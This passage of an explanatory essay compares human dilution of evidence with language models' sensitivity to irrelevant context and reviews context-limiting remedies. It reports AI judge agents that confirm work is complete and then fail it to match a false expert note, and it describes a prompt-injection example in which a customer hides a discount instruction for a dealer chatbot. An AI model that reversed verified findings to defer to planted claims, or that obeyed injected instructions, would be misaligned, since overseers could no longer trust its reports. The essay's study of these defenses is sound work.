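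In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless also got rid of dilution by warning half of their participants that some of the information might not be relevant. But Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalyzed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* and found weak support, if any, for their conversational explanation.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to keep participants from treating the evidence as something the experimenter was telling them. Their 185 online participants read about a man called Siem, accused of an assault in Paris, and rated the probability that he did it. When a witness reported that Siem had threatened the victim, the average rating rose from 59% to 66%. In another group, a second witness added that Siem took long strides and wore bright clothes, and the average hardly changed, from 63% to 61%.

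This doesn't fully remove the assumption of relevance, because jurors may suppose that a court hears witnesses for a reason. The second witness was also unreliable, which could have made the whole case look weaker. In a follow-up, Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people to predict how a jury would react, and found no dilution when the useless testimony came from the reliable witness. But the testimony about threats then came from the unreliable witness and lowered the predicted belief in guilt, so there was little incriminating evidence left to dilute.

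Recognizing useless information may not be enough to prevent dilution. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reported three experiments with 259 participants. Telling participants to distinguish useful from useless items did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the useless items before making a judgment.

Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, also found that irrelevant information in product descriptions weakened people's belief that a product would deliver a benefit, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. Meyvis and Janiszewski suggest that consumers look for signs that a product will deliver what they want and count everything else as a failure to confirm it. This would explain why a detail can lower people's judgment of a product even when they know the detail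 is useless.

In a 2004 experiment in Taiwan that gave people different goals for their thinking, dilution disappeared only when they considered the opposite conclusion. It persisted when they prepared to explain their answer to others or tried to be unbiased. The researchers thought considering the opposite gave people a second reference point from which to correct their judgment. But it may also moderate the judgments of people who see only useful evidence, which would close the gap between them and people who also see irrelevant evidence without making anyone's diluted judgment stronger.

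### Irrelevant text that shortens a model's reasoning

A model's nearest equivalent to thinking harder is writing more reasoning before it answers. *Reasoning Shift* tests whether irrelevant text changes how much reasoning a model writes. The researchers put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
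|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The accuracy losses range from 2.5 to 9.8 points. The researchers' summary gives 9% to 15%, but those figures match a different condition, in which models solved two problems in one answer. The models whose reasoning shrank by the largest proportion also lost the most accuracy, but this pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On graduate-level science questions that followed an unrelated exchange, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less reasoning and lost only 0.9 points.

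The Shakespeare didn't mislead the models in any obvious way. When the researchers examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on easier mathematics problems, they found that it occasionally mentioned *Coriolanus*, described it as irrelevant and continued with the problem. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs produced almost the same losses in the two models tested, so the text's resemblance to the task made little difference.

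Most of the missing reasoning was checking. Qwen3-32B wrote its first candidate answer after 797 tokens without the irrelevant Shakespeare text and 698 with it. After that answer, it wrote 36% less with the text than without it. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and let the model write that stretch again. The model ended its reasoning within that stretch 21% of the time without irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000.

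The model also became more confident. The researchers had it rate its confidence in the same unfinished solutions with and without the added text. For solutions it had written without Shakespeare, it chose the highest rating 62% of the time without the plays and 90% of the time with 16,000 tokens of them. Tetlock and Boettger's students, by contrast, were less confident after reading useless or opposing facts. The measures aren't equivalent, since the model rated an unfinished solution to a mathematics problem and the students rated a forecast about a person. Still, the model's greater confidence suggests that irrelevant text doesn't make models hesitant in the way that it makes people's predictions moderate.

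### Making the model check again

The researchers next took reasoning that models had written with Shakespeare's plays in context and added "Wait, let's check everything again." The models then continued reasoning with the plays either kept or removed.

| Accuracy | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer after Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare still there | 68.3% | 68.5% |
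| Extra check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% | 74.5% |

Extra checking helped a little, and more once the irrelevant text was gone. Most of Gemma's recovery came from removing the text. Qwen recovered little either way, so its original reasoning may have contained errors that a later check seldom corrected.

Prompting the models to use maximum reasoning effort gave mixed results. With the Shakespeare in the context, it raised Gemma's accuracy by 3.9 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 2.7, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2.2. Changes of this size may be partly due to chance, since there were only 400 problems. Qwen's reasoning got slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't explain its improvement.

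Training on examples with irrelevant text restored the length of a model's reasoning more than its accuracy. After the researchers trained the small model Olmo-3-7B this way, its reasoning was almost as long with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare as without. The Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training. Shorter reasoning therefore seems to be only part of the harm, and a developer who checked only the length of the reasoning would think the problem was nearly gone.

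### Longer reasoning about the wrong things

More reasoning can also make an answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models very easy counting questions whose answer was always two, with distracting material in the middle. For example, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added some statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had.

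Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when the distractors were snippets of computer code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with the probability statements, and with the code it improved with a larger reasoning budget. In their reasoning, the models that failed tried to use every piece of information in the question. Some considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors.

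Gema and colleagues studied reasoning length in two ways. They asked the model to use a larger or smaller reasoning budget, and they separately collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In the ranked answers, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for the shortest to 30% for the longest, but a larger budget did not have that effect. The long answers may therefore have been a result of the model's confusion rather than its cause. The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues, who also ranked answers by length and found that, with hard negatives in the context, longer answers were less accurate for every model and test they compared. Claude Opus 4's losses appeared under both methods, so they are better evidence that reasoning itself can do harm.

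Familiar wording can also mislead a model. One question states that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models recognized the birthday paradox and attempted a complicated solution. In the tests with set budgets, more distractors tended to improve accuracy, apparently by making the paradox harder to recognize.

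### Sleep, stress and study hours

Another test by Gema and colleagues closely resembles the experiment with Robert. Models predicted the grades of 500 students from a public dataset that lists their study hours, sleep, stress and other habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and their errors increased.

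This loosely resembles what the accountable students did when they found meaning in Robert's tennis. But sleep and stress can help predict grades, whereas Tetlock and Boettger chose facts that raters considered useless. Gema and colleagues also measured errors and correlations, not whether the predictions moved toward an average grade. With larger reasoning budgets, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and several other models showed no clear trend.

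Examples largely solved the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades, all the models made smaller errors, and Claude Opus 4's predictions kept following study hours however long it reasoned. It found the most similar students among the examples and used their grades as a guide. The examples gave it evidence about what matters that extra reasoning alone could not provide.

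These results can fit with the cases in which reasoning helps. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did no harm on GSM-IC's arithmetic problems, and even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much steadier after pseudo-words. In both cases, the task mostly determines what is relevant, and the model can use the extra steps to check its work. When a distractor looks useful, the model may instead use those steps to look for a way to apply it, which could explain why reasoning did not protect models from Akimitsu's red herrings.

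Even a clear rule doesn't always prevent mistakes, since Claude Opus 4 made some when simply counting an apple and an orange. How useful the distractor looks seems to matter at least as much as the task. The models in these reasoning tests date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at deciding when to stop.

### From "ignore it" to "remove it"

In 2023, Shi, Chen and colleagues found that models solved GSM-IC problems more accurately when instructed to ignore irrelevant information. The same year, researchers at Meta proposed System 2 Attention, in which the model rewrites its context without the irrelevant parts, then answers from the rewritten version.

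The difference between these two methods parallels Kemmelmeier's result with people. An instruction to ignore a passage leaves it in the context, where it can still receive attention weight and shorten the reasoning. Rewriting the context removes the passage, as Kemmelmeier's participants removed the useless items. But System 2 Attention relies on the model to choose correctly what to keep, so the model may keep an irrelevant passage that looks useful.

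Newer tests don't settle how much a simple instruction helps. Chun and Elkins instructed models to ignore hardship stories, but the models hardly responded to the stories anyway, so there was little effect for the instructions to reduce. Qwen3-32B's reasoning became shorter even though it labeled the Shakespeare irrelevant without any instruction, so an instruction that only helped it recognize irrelevant text would have been redundant.

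### Recognizing good evidence without using it

The same gap appears with evidence a model should use. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports, but only four of the other's. In separate requests, a model had to say which source had the better record and which version of events it supported. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

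They also varied the order of the reports in the text independently of when the events happened. That order carries no information about the events, so it is the closest thing in the study to an irrelevant cue. The table shows the size of each effect on the choice, in percentage points.

| Model | Correctly names the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of the order in the text |
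|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |

All eight models almost always identified which source had the better record, but the record's effect on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. The meaningless order of the reports affected Qwen3.5-27B's choices far more than the record did.

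Zhang, Jiang and Lu don't treat any of these choices as correct. But suppose that there are only two possible versions and nothing else separates the reports. A source that is right half the time then adds no evidence, so the version from a source that is right seven times out of eight has a probability of 0.875. A model that must choose should choose that version every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. GPT-5.4 gave little weight to the sources' records but responded strongly to whether reports came from independent observations, so a small effect doesn't always mean that a model neglects evidence in general.

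### Telling a model how to weigh the evidence

Zhang, Jiang and Lu also tried to change how three Qwen models used the records. They added one of four things to the prompt: irrelevant material, a plain restatement of the relevant facts, the same facts organized as a ledger, or the ledger plus a general rule for weighing evidence. The rule did not reveal the answer.

| Effect of swapping the records (points) | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
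|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| With irrelevant material | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With restated facts | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| With a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| With a ledger and a rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped, although the models could already identify the better record. Organizing the facts as a ledger added little, but the rule had a large effect. These models seem to have needed guidance on using the evidence more than help finding it. Similarly, Meyvis and Janiszewski's consumers could say that a detail was irrelevant but still let it affect their judgment.

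The irrelevant material reduced the effect of the useful records, as dilution would, but that effect started so close to zero that the drop means little. Added text can also weaken a bad influence. The same material reduced the effect of the order in the text from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 in Qwen3.6-27B.

None of these additions made the third model, Qwen3.5-9B, use the sources' records. Swapping the records changed its choices by less than one point in every condition, although it could usually name the better one. The rule did increase the effect of whether reports came from independent observations, from 36.2 to 58.2 points. A developer who adds such a rule would have to measure its effect on each model, because the same wording can strengthen responses to different cues in different models, and a model's ability to identify good evidence doesn't predict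 whether it will use that evidence.

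## The case for limiting context as a safety control

Kemmelmeier's participants stopped diluting their judgments only when they removed the useless items before judging. Supporters of limiting context generalize from results like this. A judge who tries to ignore material may fail without noticing, but the material cannot influence the verdict if the judge never receives it. Supporters conclude that limiting context can both improve answers and serve as a safety control, a measure people can rely on to prevent harm.

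### What a safety control must do

Chemical plants use a strict version of this idea. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* describes a device, system or action that can stop a particular accident once it has started, regardless of the cause or what the other safeguards do. Engineers also have to validate, maintain and audit it. A relief valve on a pressurized tank, for example, opens at a set pressure even if the operator is asleep, and an inspector can test it.

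*Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US workplace safety research institute NIOSH, ranks protective measures. Removing a hazard at its source comes first because it depends little on how people behave. Work rules and training rank lower, and protective equipment comes last because it helps only workers who use it correctly every time.

By these standards, a limit on context should reduce a harm that someone can state in advance, work even if the judge has no self-restraint, and be checkable by an outsider. Withholding a passage works without the judge's restraint, whereas an instruction to ignore the passage relies on it entirely. An auditor can confirm that the passage was withheld by checking a record of everything the judge received. Stating the harm is often the hardest part, because a goal like "better judgment" doesn't specify one.

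### Forensic examiners

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may look for its features in the blurred print from the crime scene. According to Itiel Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the inspector general's finding helped push the FBI's laboratory toward a more linear procedure.

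Linear sequential unmasking withholds the suspect's print until the examiner has studied the crime-scene print and recorded its distinctive features. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (2022), the procedure also restricts later changes to that record, and examiners document any they make. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of evidence, in which experts receive only the information their task requires, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

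There is good evidence that examiners need this protection. A systematic review found that case information about a suspect or crime influenced forensic practitioners or trainees in 9 of 11 studies, and that knowing an earlier decision influenced them in all 4 studies that tested it. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches, all innocent. The experimenters said that one of the three, chosen at random, had committed similar crimes in the past. Participants thought that person looked more like the perpetrator and more often misidentified them as the perpetrator.

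There is less evidence that withholding information works. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) identifies only one study of how firearms examiners check each other's work. In that study, the odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times as high when that examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. If 4% of ordinary checks ended in disagreement, about 17% of blind ones would. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that examiners at a Houston laboratory reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 blind firearms checks and resolved the differences by discussion. Blind checking reveals disagreements, but neither result shows which examiner was right.

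The method is also difficult to apply outside the laboratory. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) finds it unclear how investigators could examine a crime scene this way.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes how Bill Thompson modeled the whole process and found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when irrelevant information lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match. He was replying to some examiners' objection that context makes their decisions more accurate. They are right that a doubtful print is more likely to be the suspect's if the suspect has confessed.

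A related problem is that the court may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 20, a confession multiplies them by 4 and a fingerprint match multiplies them by 5. If the two are independent, the correct probability of guilt is 50%. But if the examiner has already let the confession raise the print's factor from 5 to 20, and the jury then multiplies by 4 for the confession, the probability is 80%. The jury can treat the confession as evidence of guilt, but it has no bearing on whether the ridges match. Unlike dilution, this error makes the case look stronger.

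### Courts and employers

US courts withhold irrelevant evidence from juries. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it changes the probability of a fact that matters to the case, which is close to requiring a likelihood ratio other than 1. Judges may also exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. A judge's ruling goes on the record, so a higher court can review it.

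The support for these rules is indirect. Steblay and colleagues found that jurors are influenced by inadmissible evidence even when a judge tells them to disregard it. This is a reason to keep such evidence from them, but it doesn't show that exclusion makes verdicts more accurate. Some exclusions serve other purposes, such as discouraging illegal searches, and may make verdicts less accurate.

Employers have less control over what they learn. Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020), in *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, consider it nearly impossible to avoid useless information about job applicants, because interviews, references and social media mix it with useful facts. They report a 2016 IBM survey in which 65% of 7,735 people who had hired someone within the year said they heard rumors about applicants at least sometimes. In an earlier experiment, people with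 hiring experience said they were less likely to use rumors than other information, but then gave both the same weight.

Dalal and colleagues therefore recommend structured hiring. Every applicant takes the same tests and answers the same interview questions, and a simple formula combines the scores with arithmetic anyone can check. The formula has no input for rumors, so a rumor can't directly change the total, however much it impressed the interviewer.

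Such formulas have outperformed human judges in earlier research. However, they weigh the useful evidence consistently as well as withholding the irrelevant, so this result supports the combination rather than withholding alone. Irrelevant impressions can still get in, as when small talk at the start of a structured interview affects the scores. A system trained on past decisions can also preserve their faults. Amazon's résumé screener, trained on ten years of mostly male résumés, learned to prefer men.

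### A fresh start for every item

One reason to limit a model's context is to make its judgment steadier. When a model reviews many items in one conversation, its earlier verdicts remain in the context as it judges each new item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those verdicts affect later ones in 75,898 calls to 11 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either in a fresh context or after 5 to 50 questions and answers about other items.

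Temkit concludes that models drift toward the prevailing verdict, and more strongly after a run of rejections. The reported numbers show a different shift. The paper's score measures the change in "no" answers after mostly negative or mixed histories, but the change in "yes" answers after mostly positive ones, so the table converts all three to the same scale.

| Earlier verdicts in the conversation | Change in "yes" answers, compared with a fresh context |
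|---|---|
| 90% "no" | +10.7 points |
| Half "yes", half "no" | +9.7 points |
| 90% "yes" | +4.9 points |

Every kind of history made the models say "yes" more often, and a history of rejections had the largest effect. In one example, GPT-4.1 Nano called a rude comment inappropriate all ten times in a fresh context, but appropriate all ten times after mostly negative verdicts on other comments. The headline effect size of −0.17 is hard to interpret because it averages scores that point in opposite directions.

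The shift may not have made the verdicts worse. Answers moved toward the verdict Temkit expected for an item by 5.1 points when the history matched that verdict, and by 11.0 points when it conflicted. All the earlier verdicts were accurate, so the models may have used them as worked examples. But a third of the items were borderline, and Temkit set their expected verdict to "yes" for convenience, so movement toward the expected verdict is only a rough measure of accuracy.

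The remaining problem is consistency, since a programmer's code may pass or fail because of what the model reviewed before it. Five earlier exchanges shifted the answers about as much as fifty did, so shortening the history is unlikely to help. Temkit suggests balancing positive and negative items when fresh contexts are too expensive, but balanced histories shifted answers almost as much as mostly negative ones.

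Starting a fresh context for every item completely prevents earlier items from influencing the verdict. This doesn't rely on the model ignoring them, and a developer can verify it from the logs. It also removes other leftover text, which can make a model less accurate on some questions even when the text is meaningless. If the harm is that one person's case affects another's, a fresh context prevents it, though the experiment doesn't show that it makes verdicts more accurate on average.

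### A note from an earlier reviewer

A fresh context doesn't help when the biasing text comes with the item being judged. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that were agents checking whether other agents had completed their tasks. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. One agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. A judge counted the rows, confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. When a note claimed that an expert had found the task unfinished, the judge again confirmed all 200 rows but failed the work, explaining that it deferred to the expert.

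Brown and colleagues tested four judges on five sets of tasks, giving each judge a note that contradicted its earlier verdict. False notes from a supposed expert overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. A casual remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work still overturned about 10%. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length, which suggests that the claim itself mattered. In people, explicit messages with no information also caused few resets.

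Having tools did not protect the judges. In most of the harmful cases involving the two Claude models, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. These judges also followed the note more often when they investigated for longer, perhaps because hard cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

The team then tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6: adding a line that told it not to defer to earlier verdicts, making it cite evidence for every requirement, giving it written advice based on its past mistakes, and adding a second check of each failing verdict. The table's last column shows what the rates would mean for a judge that gets 80 of 100 cases right without a note.

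| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 72 |
| Instruction not to defer | 5% | 12% | 78 |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% | 71 |
| Advice from past mistakes | 8% | 13% | 76 |
| Second check | 16% | 29% | 73 |
| Note withheld | 0% | 0% | 80 |

The last row is calculated, not measured, and it ignores random variation between runs. Withholding the notes looks best there because the notes always contradicted the judge. If the judge is right 80% of the time, such notes are right only 20% of the time. Notes from a human reviewer who is usually right would be worth showing to the judge.

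Brown and colleagues oppose blinding judges for this reason. They want a judge that accepts a note only when its own investigation confirms it, but this requires restraint that their judges lacked. A developer could instead borrow the forensic sequence by having the model record its verdict before it sees the note and then give a reason for any change. None of the four remedies used this order. The model might still defer to the note, much as Qwen3-8B moved toward a made-up earlier estimate, but its first verdict would remain on record for someone else to compare with the final one.

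### Hostile instructions and private data

Some text is put in a model's context to make it misbehave. "Prompt injection" means hiding instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or a product review, or writing them into a message to it. Models can be very susceptible to stray commands. In Chun and Elkins's tests, one added line more than doubled approvals.

Training and filters make prompt injection attacks harder, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that neither can guarantee safety. They think the surrounding system should provide that guarantee by making it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it.

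One of their six designs is the context-minimization pattern, which deletes material as soon as the model has finished with it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes an instruction to give a huge discount. The system works as follows:

1. The model turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers.
2. The system deletes the message from the context.
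3. The model writes its reply from the query and its results.

The instruction is gone by the time the model writes the quote, so the model doesn't have to recognize or resist it at that point.

Developers can limit context to different degrees in a medical chatbot, for example. The model summarizes a patient's symptoms, a doctor or database supplies a diagnosis, and the model explains it to the patient. In the basic version, the system deletes the patient's message before the explanation but keeps the summary. A stricter version deletes the summary too, but then the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said. A third version keeps the summary but restricts it to fixed fields with no free text, which leaves no room for an instruction and loses little if the symptoms fit the fields.

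The same approach protects private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a booking assistant that has only the access its user has. It receives the times when the user is free but not the descriptions of events, so it can't reveal those descriptions.

They also describe a résumé screener that combines several of these ideas. A separate model reads each résumé in a fresh context and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience. The system then ranks the candidates from those fields, as in structured hiring. An applicant can still exaggerate, but nothing in one résumé can affect how the system reads another.

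Here, limiting context comes closest to a true safety control because the harm is specific, the deletion happens outside the model, and an engineer can inspect the code that performs it. However, the evidence is reasoning about ten example systems, not measured attack rates. Deletion also protects only the later steps, because some model still has to read the untrusted text, and the system must restrict what that model can do.

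### Safeguards in long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to 5 turns (a question and its reply) per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that users had to clear the context after each session. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported that the company raised the session limit to 6 turns within days.

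A cap like this is simple to enforce and check. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns, so the cap seemed only a small drawback for a search tool. The company published no comparison of the chatbot's behavior with and without the cap.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a more serious harm, in which ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, but gave neither a rate nor a cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI later put an updated model's reliability at over 95% in longer, harder conversations.

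Clearing the context could restore the safeguards, but it would also remove warning signs. For example, a question about medicine doses is alarming when the user has spent an hour expressing despair, but it looks ordinary in a new conversation. Clearing the context can also remove instructions the model still needs.

OpenAI's later remedy therefore carries some context forward. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect warning signs across a conversation and introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious risk. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant,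 they improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

OpenAI designed the tests itself and didn't publish the starting rates, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The summaries also depend on a model to identify what matters, and they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Still, the harm comes partly from missing relevant context, which a cap on turns can't correct.

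### Harmless details within a case

Defending against prompt injection would be worthwhile even if models never diluted evidence, because a hostile instruction pushes the model toward a particular action, and one sentence may be enough. An expert's false note likewise changes the verdict because of what it claims. It is also unclear whether long conversations involve dilution. A model's safety training is stored in its parameters, so added messages can't take attention weight from it as they can from a written instruction in the context.

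The analogy with human dilution matters for a narrower decision, whether to delete harmless details from a single case, such as Robert's tennis or the osteoarthritis of a patient's mother. No attacker put these details there, and a fresh context for each case would not remove them. Deleting them is worthwhile only if they distort the judgment. Watanabe and colleagues' results suggest that they can, since one irrelevant sentence changed which patient description GPT-5.5 preferred.

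However, this kind of deletion is a weak safety control. It is hard to say what harm it prevents, because Sanborn and colleagues found that people were sometimes more accurate with the useless details than without them. It also moves responsibility from the judge to whoever edits the file. An auditor who doesn't understand the medical question can confirm that the editor removed the mention of osteoarthritis, but not that it was irrelevant.

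## What limiting context costs

Whoever removes the mother's osteoarthritis from a patient's file has to decide that it is irrelevant before the model makes its judgment. A decision like this can look sound at the time and turn out badly. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent whose notes include a patient's penicillin allergy. When the session grows long, the software summarizes the notes and omits the allergy, which has had no bearing on the work so far. Three turns later the agent has to choose a drug and recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

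### Cutting before the question is known

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) treat this as a mathematical problem. An algorithm shortens a record before the question is known, and the model must then answer from the shortened record alone. They prove that the shortest adequate summary is as long as the shortest adequate message in a known computer science problem, where one person sends another a single message without knowing what question the other must answer.

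Suppose a record answers 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, any of which might come up later. There are 2^1000 possible sets of answers, so a summary that always gives the right answer needs at least 1,000 bits. A shorter summary must sometimes fail, unless the summarizer knows in advance which questions will matter.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service for developers. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a particular item was among them. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for testing membership, made far fewer errors. A list like this is unusually hard to summarize because no item matters more than any other. In most real work, the next step gives some clue to what will matter.

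One way around the problem is to store the originals outside the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that keep only file names, links and saved searches in context, and load the contents when a step needs them. The agent can then decide what is relevant once it has the question. This is slower, and the agent has to recognize when to look. If nothing in its context mentions the allergy, it may have no reason to search for one.

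### Five methods compared

| Method | How it works | What the model loses | Whether the model can recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | A developer decides in advance what kinds of material the model receives | Everything else | Only if the developer lets it ask |
| Retrieval filter | A program scores passages against the question and removes those below a cutoff | Low-scoring passages, some of them useful | Yes, if it can search again |
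| Summary | A model rewrites a document or a set of notes in fewer words | Detail and exact wording | Yes, if the original still exists and the model knows to look |
| Compaction | A model summarizes an agent's whole history, and the agent continues from the summary | Detail, the reasons for earlier decisions and sometimes instructions | Facts in files, yes; instructions from the conversation, usually not |
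| Fresh sub-agent | The main agent gives part of the task to another agent with an empty context and gets back a short report | The sub-agent lacks the earlier conversation, and the main agent lacks what the sub-agent read | Partly, by asking again |

### Filters that remove useful passages

*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) tests a filter with a statistical guarantee. The developer chooses what share of the relevant passages the filter must keep, and the method sets the cutoff to meet that target. The filter met its targets while shrinking the context to between a third and a half of its original length. Strict filtering made the answers more accurate and moderate filtering barely changed their accuracy, so most of the discarded text was probably redundant or irrelevant.

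The guarantee depends on the quality of the search. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), filtering improved the consistency of answers by more than 6% in one case but reduced it by about 10% on a set of financial questions. Filtering helped when the search scored the right passages highest. When the search scored them poorly, the filter relied on those misleading scores to decide what to remove.

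Even a filter that works as intended can remove a lot of useful material. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026), two people read a sample of passages that had been sorted by a filter designed to keep text that supports an answer. Both found evidence in 14 of the 15 passages the filter had kept, but one also found it in 11 of the 15 it had removed, and the other in 12. These removals may have done little harm, since another passage can contain the same fact.

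A model's response when the needed fact is missing depends on its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that had to answer only from the passages it received. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer all 147 times, so it got none right. With no passages and no such instruction, it answered 83.7% correctly from its training, about six points better than with passages from an ordinary search. A filter that leaves only irrelevant passages can therefore be worse than one that leaves nothing, although a refusal is usually less dangerous than a confident mistake.

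### How many mistakes a filter can afford

A rough calculation shows when a filter stops being worthwhile. In Akimitsu's economics exam, models that had to explain their answers scored 0.622 without a red herring and 0.491 with one. The exam didn't test missing facts, so the calculation uses an assumed accuracy of 0.20 when a needed fact is missing.

Now imagine a filter that removes every red herring but also drops a needed fact in a share *q* of cases. Its accuracy is:

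0.622 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × q

If every input contains a red herring, accuracy without the filter is 0.491. The two are equal when *q* is 0.131 / 0.422, or about 31%. If only one input in ten contains a red herring, accuracy without the filter is already 0.609, and the break-even point falls to about 3%. In general, where *r* is the share of inputs with a red herring:

break-even q = r × (accuracy without a red herring − accuracy with one) / (accuracy without a red herring − accuracy with a fact missing)

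| Assumed accuracy with a needed fact missing | Break-even, every input has a red herring | Break-even, one input in ten has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 2.1% |
| 0.20 | 31% | 3.1% |
| 0.40 | 59% | 5.9% |

The row for 0 matches the model that declined to answer all 147 times. A model that learned the missing fact in training would lose less, so its limit would be higher. An imperfect filter has a lower limit. If it caught only half of the red herrings, the 31% limit would fall to about 18%.

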